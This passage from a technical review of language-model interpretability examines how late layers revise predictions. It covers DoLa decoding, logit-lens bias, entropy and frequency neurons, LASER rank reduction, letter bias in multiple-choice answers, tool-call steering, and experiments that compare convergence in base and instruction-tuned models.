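At each step, the program picks the layer whose distribution differs most from the final layer's, from a range of earlier layers chosen in advance. It considers only tokens whose final probability is at least a tenth of the top token's, since otherwise it could choose a very unlikely token just because its probability rose from almost nothing.

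In an invented example, "Seattle" goes from 40% to 45% and "Olympia" from 2% to 30%. Ordinary decoding picks "Seattle". DoLa picks "Olympia" because its probability has grown by a factor of 15, while that of "Seattle" has grown by a factor of about 1.1.

The original tests used Meta's first LLaMA models, whose scores on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, rose by 12 to 17 points. Part of this gain came from the scoring. Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025) point out in *Steering off Course* that Chuang and colleagues treated the contrast scores as log-probabilities without applying a softmax, which can favour answers of a certain length. With the softmax, LLaMA-7B's score on one of the benchmark's measures rose from 41% to 52%, not to the 64% originally reported.

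Da Silva and colleagues then tried DoLa on ten models from seven families. On TruthfulQA's single-answer measure, LLaMA-7B rose from 26% to 32% and Pythia-6.9B from 23% to 26%. None of the other eight improved, and Qwen 2 72B fell from 44% to 39%. On FACTOR, where the model picks the true continuation of a news text, LLaMA-7B gained 5 points, Pythia lost 3, and the others changed by at most 1.

The researchers also found a likely reason in the models they plotted, where the probabilities of correct and incorrect answers both stayed low and then began to rise at the same layer. If a right answer grows from 1% to 30% and a wrong one from 1% to 45%, dividing each by its early probability leaves the wrong one ahead. DoLa depends on the wrong answer becoming probable early and the right one late, a pattern most of these models don't show.

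DoLa has done no better with an instruction-tuned model. *A Controlled Study of Decoding-Time Truthfulness Methods on Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (Sun, 2026) tested seven DoLa settings on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. All seven scored between 58% and 60% on TruthfulQA, slightly below the 61% from ordinary decoding. The differences are close to the variation between repeated runs, and Sun had to write a new version of DoLa because the original code didn't support Llama 3. The result is decent evidence against a large gain from DoLa, but it doesn't show that DoLa makes answers worse.

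The experiments with false examples suggest a further problem for DoLa, which amplifies the probabilities that grow in the late layers. In GPT-J, the label that gains the most probability in those layers is often the false one copied from the examples, so DoLa would probably make those answers worse.

### When revision helps

Late layers can bring in more of the prompt, recall facts associated with it, and change the margins accordingly, but they have no independent way to check an answer. These changes tend to help when a detail in the prompt reverses the obvious answer and the middle layers haven't yet combined it with the rest, as in role binding or Rana's experiments with forbidden words. They tend to hurt when the detail is itself wrong or when late attention follows a shortcut. A model's average accuracy doesn't show how often each happens.

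Much of the change in the last layers neither corrects nor spoils the answer. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) finds that base and instruction-tuned models both settle on their top token in roughly the last eighth of their layers, with errors settling slightly later than correct answers. In the instruction-tuned models, the last two to four layers then raise the top token's probability to at least 95%, whether or not it is factually correct. A high output probability is therefore poor evidence that the late layers have corrected the answer.

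Late layers can also lose an answer while converting it to the required form. In *The Translation Barrier Hypothesis* (2025), models translate single words, and their intermediate layers often contain an accurate translation in a language other than the one requested. The last layers convert it into French or Indonesian but often fail with Marathi, which has much less training text. Stopping at a middle layer would not fix these errors, because the translation there is still in the wrong language.

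## Whether the output matrix favours some tokens

A bias in the output stage might also explain what the late layers do. The unembedding and the final normalisation might favour certain tokens, especially frequent ones such as "the", regardless of the question. The right answer could then score higher than every other answer but lower than "the", or a near-tie between two option letters could go to the more common letter. The late layers would either have to overcome this bias or would add to it.

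### What a fixed matrix can explain

A token's logit is the dot product of the normalised state and the token's unembedding vector, so the model multiplies the matching numbers in the two and adds up the results. In an invented model whose vectors have only two numbers, the unembedding vector for "Paris" is (1, 0.2) and the one for "the" is (0.3, 1).

| State | Logit of "Paris" | Logit of "the" |
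|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) | 1 × 2 + 0.2 × 1 = 2.2 | 0.3 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 1.6 |
| (2, 3) | 1 × 2 + 0.2 × 3 = 2.6 | 0.3 × 2 + 1 × 3 = 3.6 |

"Paris" scores higher in the first state and "the" in the second. The first number, which provides most of the support for "Paris", is 2 in both states, so the model still has the answer. Only the second number has grown, and it raises the score of "the" five times as much as the score of "Paris".

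The unembedding determines which tokens a change in the state favours, but it can't cause the change, because it is the same in both rows. If "the" overtakes "Paris" between two layers, some layer must have moved the state in a direction that favours "the".

The final normalisation divides the whole state by one number, which can't change the order of the tokens either. Halving (2, 3) leaves "the" ahead by 1.8 to 1.3, although its share of the probability between the two falls from 73% to 62%. But the normalisation also multiplies each number in the state by a learned weight, called a gain, which can change the order. With gains of 1.5 and 0.5, the state (2, 3) becomes (3, 1.5), and "Paris" is ahead by 3.3 to 2.4.

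The gains are the same for every prompt, so they act as part of the output matrix, and their effect can be considerable. In *Tool Calling Is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) report a cosine of 0.81 (an angle of about 36 degrees) between the unembedding vectors they use from Gemma 3 4B and the same vectors after scaling by the gains.

Some models have a built-in bias for or against particular tokens. GPT-2's final normalisation adds a fixed vector after rescaling, which raises or lowers each token's score by its own fixed amount, whatever the prompt. Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024) note in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* that Llama's normalisation has no such vector. In Llama, a token can therefore have a general advantage only if the states that reach the output matrix tend to point towards that token's vector. This depends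 on the layers that produce those states as much as on the matrix.

### The tilt in the logit lens

The logit lens applies the output matrix to states from earlier layers, where the matrix strongly favours some tokens. Belrose and colleagues measured this bias in GPT-Neo-2.7B. For each layer, they averaged the lens's probabilities over many positions in ordinary text, did the same for the model's final output, and calculated the KL divergence between the two averages. The divergence could be close to zero even if the lens was uncertain about individual words, as long as its average matched the model's.

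The divergence was around 4 to 5 bits at most layers. This means that tokens are, on average, 16 to 32 times as probable in the final output as in the lens's output (a geometric mean, weighted by the final probabilities). For comparison, the average outputs of Pythia 160M and Pythia 12B, two finished models of very different size, differ by only 0.0068 bits. The lens's bias lasts almost to the end of the network. The tuned lens has a much smaller bias.

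A token may therefore lead at layer 20 because the lens is biased towards it, then fall behind by the last layer without any late layer acting on that token in particular. The preprint on wrong-dips subtracts one prompt's margin from another's, which removes this bias if it is the same for both prompts.

These figures reveal little about bias in the model's own output, because the measure uses the final output as its standard, which makes that output's bias zero by definition. GPT-Neo is also one of the models on which the logit lens works worst. In the models that Gupta and colleagues tested, rare tokens dominated the lens's early readings, so the lens does not consistently favour frequent words.

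### Neurons that change only the confidence

Stolfo and colleagues studied neurons in the last MLP, whose outputs go straight to the final normalisation and the unembedding. Some of these neurons have unusually large output weights but hardly affect any logit directly. Earlier work had named them entropy neurons because they change the entropy of the output, but it wasn't clear how they did so.

GPT-2 Small's residual stream is a vector of 768 numbers, and about a dozen directions in this space have almost no effect on any token's logit through the unembedding. The entropy neurons write almost exclusively to those directions. This increases the vector's length, so the final normalisation divides by a larger number and all the logits shrink together, as when the state (2, 3) was halved.

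To test this, the researchers replaced a neuron's activation with its average, once letting the normalisation scale change in response and once keeping it fixed. Fixing the scale made no significant difference for 100 randomly chosen neurons, but it made a large difference for six entropy neurons, in some cases leaving only a small fraction of their effect on the model's prediction error.

Stolfo and colleagues found entropy neurons in GPT-2, Pythia, Phi-2, Gemma 2B and LLaMA2 7B, but they name no instruction-tuned versions. In LLaMA2 7B, removing these neurons changed the output's entropy but rarely the top token. The strongest one in GPT-2 Small seems to work as a hedge, slightly worsening correct predictions and limiting the damage from confident mistakes. When a text repeated an earlier passage, holding this neuron at its average from before the repetition reduced the output's entropy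 by up to 70%.

The late layers can therefore widen or narrow the convergence gap considerably without changing the answer or format. Direct logit attribution does not detect this because it treats the normalisation scale as fixed. A change of scale might also have contributed to the late suppression that Rios-Sialer and colleagues could not trace to any component, since scaling up all the logits lowers the probability of every token whose logit is below the probability-weighted average.

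### Neurons that act on word frequency

Stolfo and colleagues also discovered neurons that do change the order of tokens, according to how common the tokens are. They used Pythia 410M because its training text is public, which allowed them to count how often each token occurs. From the counts they built a direction in which each token's logit changes in proportion to the logarithm of its frequency:

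- new logit = old logit + *a* · (ln frequency − average ln frequency)

Suppose one word makes up 5% of a text and another 0.001%. The logarithm of their ratio is 8.5, so with *a* at 0.1 the common word has an advantage of 0.85 over the rare one, whatever the question. If "A" were ten times as frequent as "B", the same setting would give "A" an advantage of 0.23, enough to decide little more than a near-tie.

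The researchers removed neurons from the last layer one at a time, with and without holding the logits fixed along this direction. Several neurons had much less effect with the direction fixed, so they evidently act through word frequency. Pythia 1B and GPT-2 Small have such neurons too.

Raising the activation of one of these neurons, in Pythia 410M, brings the output closer to the overall token frequencies in the training text. It does this by suppressing common tokens and promoting rare ones. Stolfo and colleagues conclude that the model has an average bias towards predicting common tokens more often than their frequency warrants, and that this neuron counteracts the bias.

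This is the best evidence here for a late component that works against a tilt towards frequent tokens. However, the tilt may not come from the output matrix or be a fault. Almost any sentence rules out most rare words, so a prediction that uses the context well gives them far less probability than their overall frequency in the language. Even an ideal model would therefore seem to favour common words when compared with overall frequencies.

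### Answers behind "the"

Sharma, Ash and Misra (2023), in *The Truth is in There*, found a way to recover answers that a model ranked below generic words. Their method, layer-selective rank reduction (LASER), uses singular value decomposition to split a weight matrix into components of decreasing strength, then discards the weaker ones, sometimes as many as 99%. It usually changes only one matrix in one layer and requires no further training.

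They first tested GPT-J on CounterFact, a set of facts such as Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue. Trimming one late MLP matrix raised the share of questions for which the model ranked the correct answer first from 13.3% to 24.1%. Trimming MLP matrices made results worse in early layers and better from around layer 20. Trimming attention matrices brought much smaller gains. Most of the facts the model recovered appeared rarely in its training text.

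On the questions that LASER corrected, the original model had often answered "a", "the" or "of". When Sharma and colleagues kept only the weak components, which LASER removes, the model gave either frequent words or wrong answers of the right type. They suggest that a matrix can hold several conflicting answers, which combine to produce a generic word.

LASER leaves the output matrix unchanged. If "the" loses its lead after a change to one late MLP, the output matrix alone can't have produced that lead. The MLP was moving the state in a direction that favours "the".

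*Distributional Associations vs In-Context Reasoning* (Chen, Bruna and Bietti, 2024) gives Pythia-1B's probabilities for one prompt, "Madrid is located in", before and after LASER.

| Next token | Original model | After LASER |
|---|---|---|
| "the" | 49.9% | 2.7% |
| "Spain" | 7.9% | 30.0% |
| "a" | 6.9% | 0.2% |
| "southern" | 2.3% | 4.4% |
| "northern" | 2.1% | 4.6% |

"Spain" goes from 1.8 logits behind "the" to 2.4 ahead, while its lead over "northern" grows only from 1.3 to 1.9, so most of the change is in output formatting. The original model already had the right country, since it continued with "the north of Spain", although Madrid is in the centre. Ending the prompt with "the country of" also made "Spain" the top prediction, without any change to the weights.

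CounterFact scores only the first token, so some of GPT-J's improvement there could also be a change in the form of the answer. That doesn't explain all of LASER's gains, because GPT-J's accuracy at inferring a person's gender from a short biography rose from 70.9% to 97.5% on a test that compared only the valid labels. A general preference for one label could explain the low original score, but the study doesn't report errors by label.

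LASER also made GPT-J slightly worse at predicting ordinary text, where "the" is often the right word. Its benefits varied by model and task. Llama 2 7B gained only 2 points on CounterFact, and GPT-J did not improve on HotPotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts.

### Where the preference for generic words comes from

Chen and colleagues trained a two-layer transformer on sequences of characters to see how a preference for generic words develops. One trigger character was followed half the time by a target character and half the time by a generic one. The generic character was always the same, but the target differed from sequence to sequence, so the model had to look it up in the context.

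The trained model correctly gave the generic character a probability of about 50%. Removing the second layer's MLP raised the probability of the target to about 98%. The MLP had learned to predict the generic character after the trigger, while attention had learned to find the target.

The unembedding matrix stayed fixed at random values throughout training, so it could not have learned a preference for the generic character. The model still favoured that character strongly. This is the clearest evidence that a preference for generic tokens can arise without a biased output matrix, although real models train their output matrices.

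A simplified one-layer model helps explain why the MLP learns the preference. In a single training step, the MLP can learn the generic token from a few examples, while attention needs roughly as many examples as there are tokens in the vocabulary because its signal is noisier. Pythia-1B, a larger model, also learned the generic token first. It predicted "the" after "Madrid is located in" from about the tenth training step and learned to favour "Spain" only much later.

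Chen and colleagues also tried LASER on an instruction-tuned model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. LASER raised its GSM8K score from 72.6% to 73.6% with one solved example in the prompt, but lowered it from 79.7% to 77.0% with the usual eight. Microsoft's Phi-3 gained 10 points with one example and lost a fraction of a point with eight.

The solved examples may already do much of what LASER does by showing the model what form the answer should take. But GSM8K requires long written solutions, so we can't tell from these scores whether LASER removed generic words or improved the calculations. The small changes in Llama give little reason to think that generic words hide many correct answers in this instruction-tuned model.

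### A preference for certain letters

Many models choose some option letters more often than others, regardless of the options' content. *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors* (2023) considers two possible causes, a preference for the letter itself and a preference for the position in the list where that letter normally appears. Only a preference for the letter could come from the output matrix, because the matrix does not encode the order of the options.

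The researchers measured the bias by how much accuracy varies with the letter of the correct option. A model that favours "A" will score higher when "A" is right. Shuffling the letters, so that "B" no longer always marked the second option, had little effect on this measure. Removing the letters and scoring the text of each option reduced it notably. The researchers concluded that a preference for certain letters is one of the main causes of the bias.

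The shuffling is the cleaner test, because removing the letters also changes what the model has to predict. In the 13- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2, however, removing the letters slightly increased the bias on MMLU and ARC. Preferences for letters and for positions may have partly cancelled each other out in those models.

Even a pure preference for "A" doesn't show that the unembedding is responsible, since an MLP that added roughly the same vector for every multiple-choice prompt would have the same effect. The logit lens readings of Qwen 2.5 1.5B Instruct also fit an unembedding bias poorly, because "A" led early but had lost its lead by layer 22. Either later layers removed the preference, or the lens had exaggerated it.

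Prior correction, a common remedy, treats the preference as constant. As *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (2026) describes it, the method estimates how much probability each letter gets in general and divides by that estimate. If "A" gets 40% and "B" 20%, this subtracts ln 2, or about 0.69, from the log-probability margin of "A" over "B". Their order then changes only on questions where "A" led by less than 0.69.

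The bias score can fall without the model's answers becoming more stable, though. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* presents every question in four orders, so that each option appears once in every position. The bias score then equals the share of questions on which the model's choice changes with the order, multiplied by how unevenly its choices on those questions favour particular letters. If the choice changes on 40% of questions, a correction could halve the unevenness, and so halve the score, without reducing that 40%.

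Neither study locates the preference in a particular layer. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* mentions that Choi and colleagues (2025) reduce the bias by intervening on the model instead of correcting its output. Such interventions could help show which components produce the bias.

### How far a boosted token gets

The tool-calling study by Wu and colleagues tests more directly how much a fixed advantage for some tokens can affect a model's choice. A language model calls a tool by writing its name. The prompts ended just before the name, inside an opened JSON object, so the format was already fixed and the model only had to choose among 15 tools.

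In one control experiment, the researchers added a constant to the logit of another tool's first token. The table shows how often this made the model call that tool instead.

| Added to the logit | Gemma 3 4B | Qwen 3 4B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 5 | 0% | 0% | 6.7% |
| 10 | 3.3% | 0% | 33.3% |
| 20 | 23.3% | 66.7% | 66.7% |

An advantage of 5 logits multiplies a token's odds by about 150, yet it almost never changed the choice. Most requests named their task plainly, such as asking for the weather in Tokyo, so the right tool presumably led by a wide margin. A bias of one or two logits in the output matrix would not matter for such requests, but it could for exam questions where the answer letters have close logits.

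Wu and colleagues' main method was more effective. For each tool, they averaged the last-position states from a few example requests. They then subtracted one tool's average from another's to get a steering direction, which they added to the state of a new request. At the last layer, this might work only because the direction raises the logit of the new tool's name. To test this, they removed the direction's components along the output vectors of the 15 tool names.

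| Model | Depth | Calls switched by the whole direction | Calls switched without the output-aligned parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 64% | 97% | 97% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 82% | 100% | 73% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Qwen 3 4B | 71% | 93% | 93% |
| Qwen 3 4B | 89% | 93% | 60% |
| Qwen 3 4B | 100% | 93% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 68% | 93% | 93% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 77% | 93% | 73% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 100% | 97% | 0% |

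At about two thirds of the depth, the direction works just as well without the output-aligned parts, so the later layers must convert what remains into a preference for the tool's name. At the last layer the effect disappears, as the architecture implies, because no later layers remain to do the conversion. The intermediate rows are more informative because they suggest that the conversion is already under way at around 80% of the depth. Each figure is based on only 30 pairs of tools, and a matching first token is enough to count as a switch.

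### Base and instruction-tuned models compared

Wu and colleagues also compared how closely the steering directions line up with the output vectors in base and instruction-tuned models. At the last layer, the alignment was 1.5 to 1.9 times as strong after instruction tuning. The cosine similarity rose from 0.07 to 0.12 in Gemma 3 4B and from 0.12 to 0.18 in Llama 3.1 8B, while random directions averaged about 0.013.

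This is one of the few measurements of output geometry that covers both kinds of model. It uses the output vectors of whichever tools the requests call for. A stronger alignment means that the model's last state differs between requests more in the directions that separate the tools' names. It doesn't measure whether some names have an advantage on every request, so it isn't evidence of a built-in bias towards certain tokens.

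Part of the difference could also come from how well the models do the task. Without steering, the instruction-tuned Gemma named the right tool for 14 of the 15 test requests, and its base model did so for 10. The instruction-tuned Llama named the right tool for all 15, and its base model for 13. If a model's prediction of the tool name is less certain, its last state will point less clearly towards any name. The prompts also differed, because only the instruction-tuned models received their chat templates.

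The stronger alignment doesn't fully explain why steering works better after instruction tuning, either. Wu and colleagues isolated the part of each direction that points along the target's output vector and scaled it up to the full direction's length. This scaled part switched nearly all calls in both base and instruction-tuned models.

Instruction tuning could have changed the states, the output vectors, or both. To help tell which, one could pass the base model's last states through the instruction-tuned model's normalisation and unembedding, and the instruction-tuned model's last states through the base model's.

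## Whether instruction-tuned models settle later than their base models

The third explanation for the late layers' behavior is that post-training changed them. If it did, an instruction-tuned model should approach its final prediction differently from its base model, even when both read the same text. *The Convergence Gap* (Zhou, May 2026), a single-author preprint, is the most direct test. It compared six open instruction-tuned models with their base models and found that the instruction-tuned ones stayed further from their final predictions until later layers. It is harder to tell how much of this delay comes from the late layers themselves, and whether it concerns the answer or its format.

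### Distance from a model's own final prediction

Zhou measures this distance with the convergence gap. With *p*_l for the distribution at layer *l* and *p*_L for the final one, the formula is:

- convergence gap at layer *l* = KL(*p*_l || *p*_L) = sum over all tokens of *p*_l · ln(*p*_l ÷ *p*_L)

Suppose "A" and "The" are the only tokens, with probabilities of 60% and 40% after layer 20, and 90% and 10% at the output. The gap at layer 20 is 0.6 · ln(0.6 ÷ 0.9) + 0.4 · ln(0.4 ÷ 0.1), which comes to −0.24 + 0.55, or 0.31 nats.

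This formula weights each token by its probability at the intermediate layer. The gaps calculated earlier for the invented models used the final probabilities as weights, so the numbers aren't directly comparable. Zhou's version is more sensitive to tokens that are still likely at the intermediate layer but very unlikely in the output. In the invented 32-layer model, where "The" loses nearly all its probability after layer 20, the gap at that layer is 3.1 nats by Zhou's formula instead of 2.0. Dropping a conversational opening in the last layers therefore adds a lot to the gap.

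The six models are Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B, OLMo 2 7B, DeepSeek-V2-Lite, Gemma 3 4B and Qwen 3 4B. Zhou gave the base models plain prompts and the instruction-tuned models prompts in their chat templates, and measured each model at between 164,000 and 1.38 million token positions. With the tuned lens, the late gap was larger after instruction tuning in all six pairs. The figures below give this excess, which is the instruction-tuned model's gap minus its base model's.

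### Controls for confidence and for the text

A model that ends up more confident has a larger gap even if its earlier layers work the same way. In the two-token example, if the output were 95% and 5% instead of 90% and 10%, the gap at layer 20 would rise from 0.31 to 0.56 nats with no change at layer 20. Instruction-tuned models often end with very high probabilities, so this alone could produce an excess.

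Zhou therefore matched positions from the two models on three features of the final prediction: the top token's probability, the entropy, and the top token's lead over the second-ranked token. At least 80% of the positions had a match. The late excess was still 0.425 nats with the logit lens and 0.762 with the tuned lens, and both intervals were well above zero. The two lenses tend to err in opposite directions, so finding an excess with both is reassuring.

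Two further measures do not use the final prediction. One is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric variant of the KL divergence, between the predictions at neighbouring layers. It was 0.052 higher in the instruction-tuned models, so their predictions were still changing more from layer to layer. The other counts how many times the top token has yet to change before the output. The instruction-tuned models had 0.203 more changes per position, or about one extra change for every five positions.

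The second count is closest to the meaning of "settled" used so far, because it depends on the ranking of the tokens and not on their probabilities. But it covers the whole vocabulary, so a switch from "Sure" to "The" counts as much as a switch from "A" to "B". It is also small enough to fit the results of *The Alignment Paradox*, in which both kinds of model settled on their top token at similar depths.

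Predictions matched on confidence can still come from different text. In the main comparison, the base version of Mistral contributed 1.38 million positions and the instruction-tuned version only 0.5 million, so the two evidently processed different text. Equally confident predictions might complete a familiar name in one and continue a numbered list in the other. Since different types of token emerge at different depths, some of the excess could come from differences in what the models were writing.

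To remove this difference, Zhou had the instruction-tuned model write one reply to each prompt, then fed that reply to both models. The instruction-tuned model processed each reply twice, once with its chat template and once without. Zhou also did the reverse, feeding both models replies written by the base model. The table gives the late excess in nats, measured with the logit lens. The first two rows come from four of the models.

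| Reply written by | Positions compared | Excess with the template | Excess without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction-tuned model | All | 1.181 | 0.549 |
| Instruction-tuned model | Matched on the final prediction | 0.548 | 0.202 |
| Base model | All | 0.610 | 0.429 |
| Base model | Matched on the final prediction | 0.025 | 0.012 |

On the instruction-tuned model's own replies, leaving out the template cuts the excess from 1.181 to 0.549, so more than half of the delay depends on a few control tokens in the prompt. Zhou argues that developers trained these models to be used with the template, and that plain prompts are an unusual input for them. That is a good reason to report the higher figure for normal use. The lower figure better isolates what training did to the weights, because both models then read the same tokens.

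Matching on the final prediction also removes about half of the excess. With both controls in place, 0.202 nats remain, about a sixth of the original difference. So the instruction-tuned models do seem to approach their predictions later, but much of the difference in the raw curves comes from the template and from more confident outputs. (The extra confidence has its own unsolved origin. Du (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, found that entropy neurons can't account for the differences in confidence between base and post-trained models.)

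The last row of the table fits the general claim least well. On replies written by the base model, the matched excess is practically zero, with an interval from −0.183 to 0.233. The matching was less even in this test, and Zhou uses it only as weak support because the unmatched difference still has the same sign. But the interval excludes the 0.548 found on the other replies. The delay may therefore be largely specific to the kind of text that an instruction-tuned model writes, rather than a general slowing of the late layers. Such text is still what matters to users.

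A separate group reports a similar delay with another measure. In *The Diminishing Returns of Early-Exit Decoding in Modern LLMs*, Wei, Du and colleagues (2026) studied whether stopping a model before its last layer could save time. They calculated the cosine between each layer's logits and the final logits. In Qwen3-4B, the post-trained versions' logits generally became similar to their final logits at later layers than the base model's did. Multiplying all the logits by the same factor leaves the cosine unchanged, so a last layer that only scaled up the logits couldn't produce this result.

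The comparison covers only one model family, which is also one of Zhou's six. Wei and colleagues also found that longer pretraining has a similar effect. In Pythia-12B, the intermediate layers became less similar to the output during pretraining, and by the final checkpoint a long stretch of middle layers had low similarity to it. A model can therefore come to settle later without instruction tuning, so the delay may partly reflect additional training of any kind.

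### Exchanging blocks of MLPs

Even a delay that shows up in the late layers could have its cause earlier in the stack. If the middle layers of an instruction-tuned model pass on a less finished state, the late layers have more left to do, whether or not training changed them. Zhou tested this by exchanging MLPs between the two models. For Llama 3.1 8B, with 32 layers counted from 0, the experiment goes as follows:

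1. Choose a fixed text, so that both models process the same tokens.
2. Run the base model and record its convergence gap over the last 20% of layers.
3. Replace the MLPs in layers 19 to 31 with those from the instruction-tuned model, keeping the base model's attention heads and all its other layers.
4. Run this hybrid on the same text and measure its gap relative to its own final prediction.
5. Subtract the first gap from the second.

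Zhou repeated this with the early MLPs (layers 0 to 12) and the middle ones (9 to 21), then put base MLPs into the instruction-tuned model. The table gives the average change in nats over five models. It excludes DeepSeek-V2-Lite because that is a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token to a few of many small MLPs, so exchanging them is a different intervention.

| MLPs exchanged | Instruction-tuned MLPs put into the base model | Base MLPs put into the instruction-tuned model |
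|---|---|---|
| Early | −0.03 | −0.10 |
| Middle | −0.05 | −0.23 |
| Late | +0.34 | −0.51 |

Replacing the base model's late MLPs with those from the instruction-tuned model makes the base model settle later, and the reverse swap makes the instruction-tuned model settle earlier. All five models show both effects. The first swap adds 0.61 nats in Gemma, 0.49 in Qwen, and an average of 0.20 in the other three models. The reverse swap removes 0.82 nats in Gemma, 1.02 in Qwen, and an average of 0.24 in the other three.

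To test whether layers this close to the output are sensitive to any disturbance, Zhou replaced the change that the late instruction-tuned MLPs make to the residual stream with a matched random one, using 120 prompts per model. The random change added 0.003 nats, compared with 0.327 for the real MLPs, so the size of the change can't explain the effect. But a random change is a weak control, because trained MLPs write in directions that affect particular tokens and a random vector mostly doesn't. Late MLPs from a copy of the base model trained further on ordinary text would have been a stricter control.

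The experiment also locates the effect only roughly. Each block spans about 40% of the model's depth, and neighbouring blocks overlap, so "late" covers everything from layer 19 of Llama onwards. Zhou ran a further audit with blocks of different widths and positions, on 600 prompts and the first 128 tokens of each reply. These are the changes over the last 20% of layers:

| MLPs exchanged in the audit | Instruction-tuned MLPs put into the base model | Base MLPs put into the instruction-tuned model |
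|---|---|---|
| Half-width block just before the late one | −0.001 | −0.384 |
| Whole late block | +0.070 | −0.625 |
| Front half of the late block | +0.008 | −0.352 |
| Central half | +0.022 | −0.352 |
| Final half | +0.050 | −0.443 |
| Final quarter | +0.033 | −0.347 |

In the audit, putting the late instruction-tuned MLPs into the base model adds 0.070 nats (interval −0.048 to 0.189), about a fifth of the original 0.34. The effect is clearer across the swapped layers, at 0.365 nats, but most of it is gone by the last 20% of the stack. It is therefore doubtful that late instruction-tuned MLPs are enough to delay a base model's prediction until the end of the stack.

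The evidence from the reverse exchange is stronger. Base MLPs in the late block remove 0.625 nats, and the interval excludes zero. However, base MLPs in the block just before it remove 0.384 nats, slightly more than those in the front or central half of the late block. These figures don't show a boundary where the delay begins, and Zhou doesn't claim one. Zhou describes the late MLPs as the most effective of the tested places to intervene on the delay, not as a separate module for following instructions.

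One possible reason for the asymmetry is that the late layers need suitable input. Zhou (2026) found in *Same Targets, Different Computation* that the late layers of instruction-tuned models affect the logit margin between tokens much more when they receive states from their own model's earlier layers than when they receive states from the base model.

A second reason is that an exchange also changes the final prediction, against which the hybrid's gap is measured. If base MLPs make an instruction-tuned model less confident at the output, its gap shrinks even where the intermediate predictions stay the same. This could happen whichever layers receive the base MLPs, which would explain why nearly every block in the reverse exchange seems to matter. Matching on final confidence halved the excess in the replay test, but the exchange results don't include that matching, so part of the 0.34 and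 the 0.51 may come from changes in final confidence.

The comparison also covers only blocks of MLPs. Late attention produces much of the effect when a model suppresses a forbidden word or copies a false label, and post-training may have changed it as well. Swapping attention heads could change the gap as much as swapping MLPs does, or more.

### What Gemma loses with its old late MLPs

The gap and the exchanges don't show what the delay is for. To examine this, Zhou replaced the MLPs in layers 20 to 33 of the 34-layer instruction-tuned Gemma 3 4B with those from its base model, then let it write freely, up to 512 tokens per reply. This is a more specific test than removing late layers because the base MLPs still do what they learned in pretraining, so the model should mostly lose what post-training added to them.

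| Test | Prompts | Instruction-tuned Gemma | With late base MLPs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score for assistant style | 225 | 4.733 | 3.929 |
| Follows the requested format | 68 | 57.4% | 41.2% |
| MMLU, choosing among the options | 60 | 51.7% | 48.3% |
| Reasoning problems, exact answer | 40 | 85.0% | 92.5% |

The style score falls by 0.8 points, and in blind comparisons the unaltered model's reply wins on 94.7% of the prompts. Inserting early base MLPs leaves the style score at 4.751, so swapping in base MLPs doesn't always make the model lose its style. Accuracy hardly changes. The altered model answers 2 fewer MMLU questions correctly, solves 3 more reasoning problems, and follows the requested format on 11 fewer prompts.

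This is the most direct evidence so far that post-training changed the late layers' role in output formatting more than their role in answer selection. The model could evidently still choose an option, work out a solution, and state it in a form the scoring program recognised, but it behaved less like an assistant and complied less with format instructions.

The samples are small, though. With 60 questions, the standard error on the MMLU score is about 6 points, so the test could miss a moderate loss of accuracy, and even the drop in format compliance is only just large enough to distinguish from chance. Zhou also picked Gemma because the late exchanges had some of their largest effects in that model, and results for the other models were noisier. In OLMo 2, where base MLPs removed only 0.14 nats, the same exchange might have no visible effect on the replies. "Assistant style" is also broader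 than formatting in the narrow sense used here, since it can include tone and helpfulness.

Other comparisons of base and instruction-tuned models fit the idea that answer selection changes less. Du found that post-training leaves factual knowledge stored in the same places. Chen and colleagues compared the effects of individual attention heads in Llama-3.1-8B before and after instruction tuning, using questions on which a user suggests a wrong answer. The later heads, which retrieve the model's answer, had nearly the same effects in both versions. The early heads that carry the user's opinion became stronger, and the average effect of the ten strongest rose from 0.051 to 0.116. Post-training can therefore change a model's answer by making its early layers give more weight to a cue such as the user's opinion.

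Instruction tuning may still have changed selection in some models, since it deepened their wrong-dip. The convergence gap can't isolate that deepening.

### A larger change in the middle

An older study places the main effect of instruction tuning well before the late layers. In *Layer by Layer*, Zhao, Ziser and Cohen (2024) trained Llama 2 7B on more than 60 language tasks at once, including translation, summarisation and sentiment analysis. They also trained a separate copy on each task alone, as a reference for what a layer looks like when it specialises in one task.

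At each layer, they used centred kernel alignment (CKA) to compare the models' states at the last token of many instructions. CKA is high when instructions with similar states in one model also have similar states in the other. It ignores rotations and changes of scale, so two models can score high even if they store the same information in different directions.

In the base model, similarity to the single-task copies fell from layer to layer and varied widely between tasks. Tasks such as sentiment analysis were already well represented, while translation and summarisation were not. The instruction-tuned model followed a different course, which Zhao and colleagues divide into three parts:

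| Layers | Name | Similarity of the instruction-tuned model to the single-task copies |
|---|---|---|
| 1–9 | Shared | Lower than the base model's for many tasks, which suggests more general states |
| 10–15 | Transition | High for all tasks |
| 16–32 | Refinement | Still high, with no further large change |

The largest difference from the base model arises in the transition layers, less than halfway through the stack. Two other measurements are consistent with this. From layer 10 to layer 15, the instruction-tuned model's states separated into clearer groups by task, and describing their variation began to take more dimensions than it did for the base model's states.

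Zhou notes that the late MLP blocks in *The Convergence Gap* fall within the refinement layers and calls the overlap suggestive. The overlap is weak support, because the refinement layers make up more than half of the stack and would contain almost any block described as late. The two studies also measure different things. A model could represent by layer 15 that the prompt calls for a French translation, and CKA would detect this. The model could still need its late MLPs to raise the right French token above the others, which only the convergence gap would show. On that reading, instruction tuning changed both the middle and the late layers, and the late delay arises partly because the late layers receive new information.

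The division into three parts is uncertain, because Zhao and colleagues couldn't identify any transition layers on seven tasks that the model had not seen in training. They studied only one model and trained it with LoRA, which may produce smaller or differently placed changes than training all the weights. The tasks were conventional language exercises rather than conversations, so the results have little bearing on openings such as "Sure".

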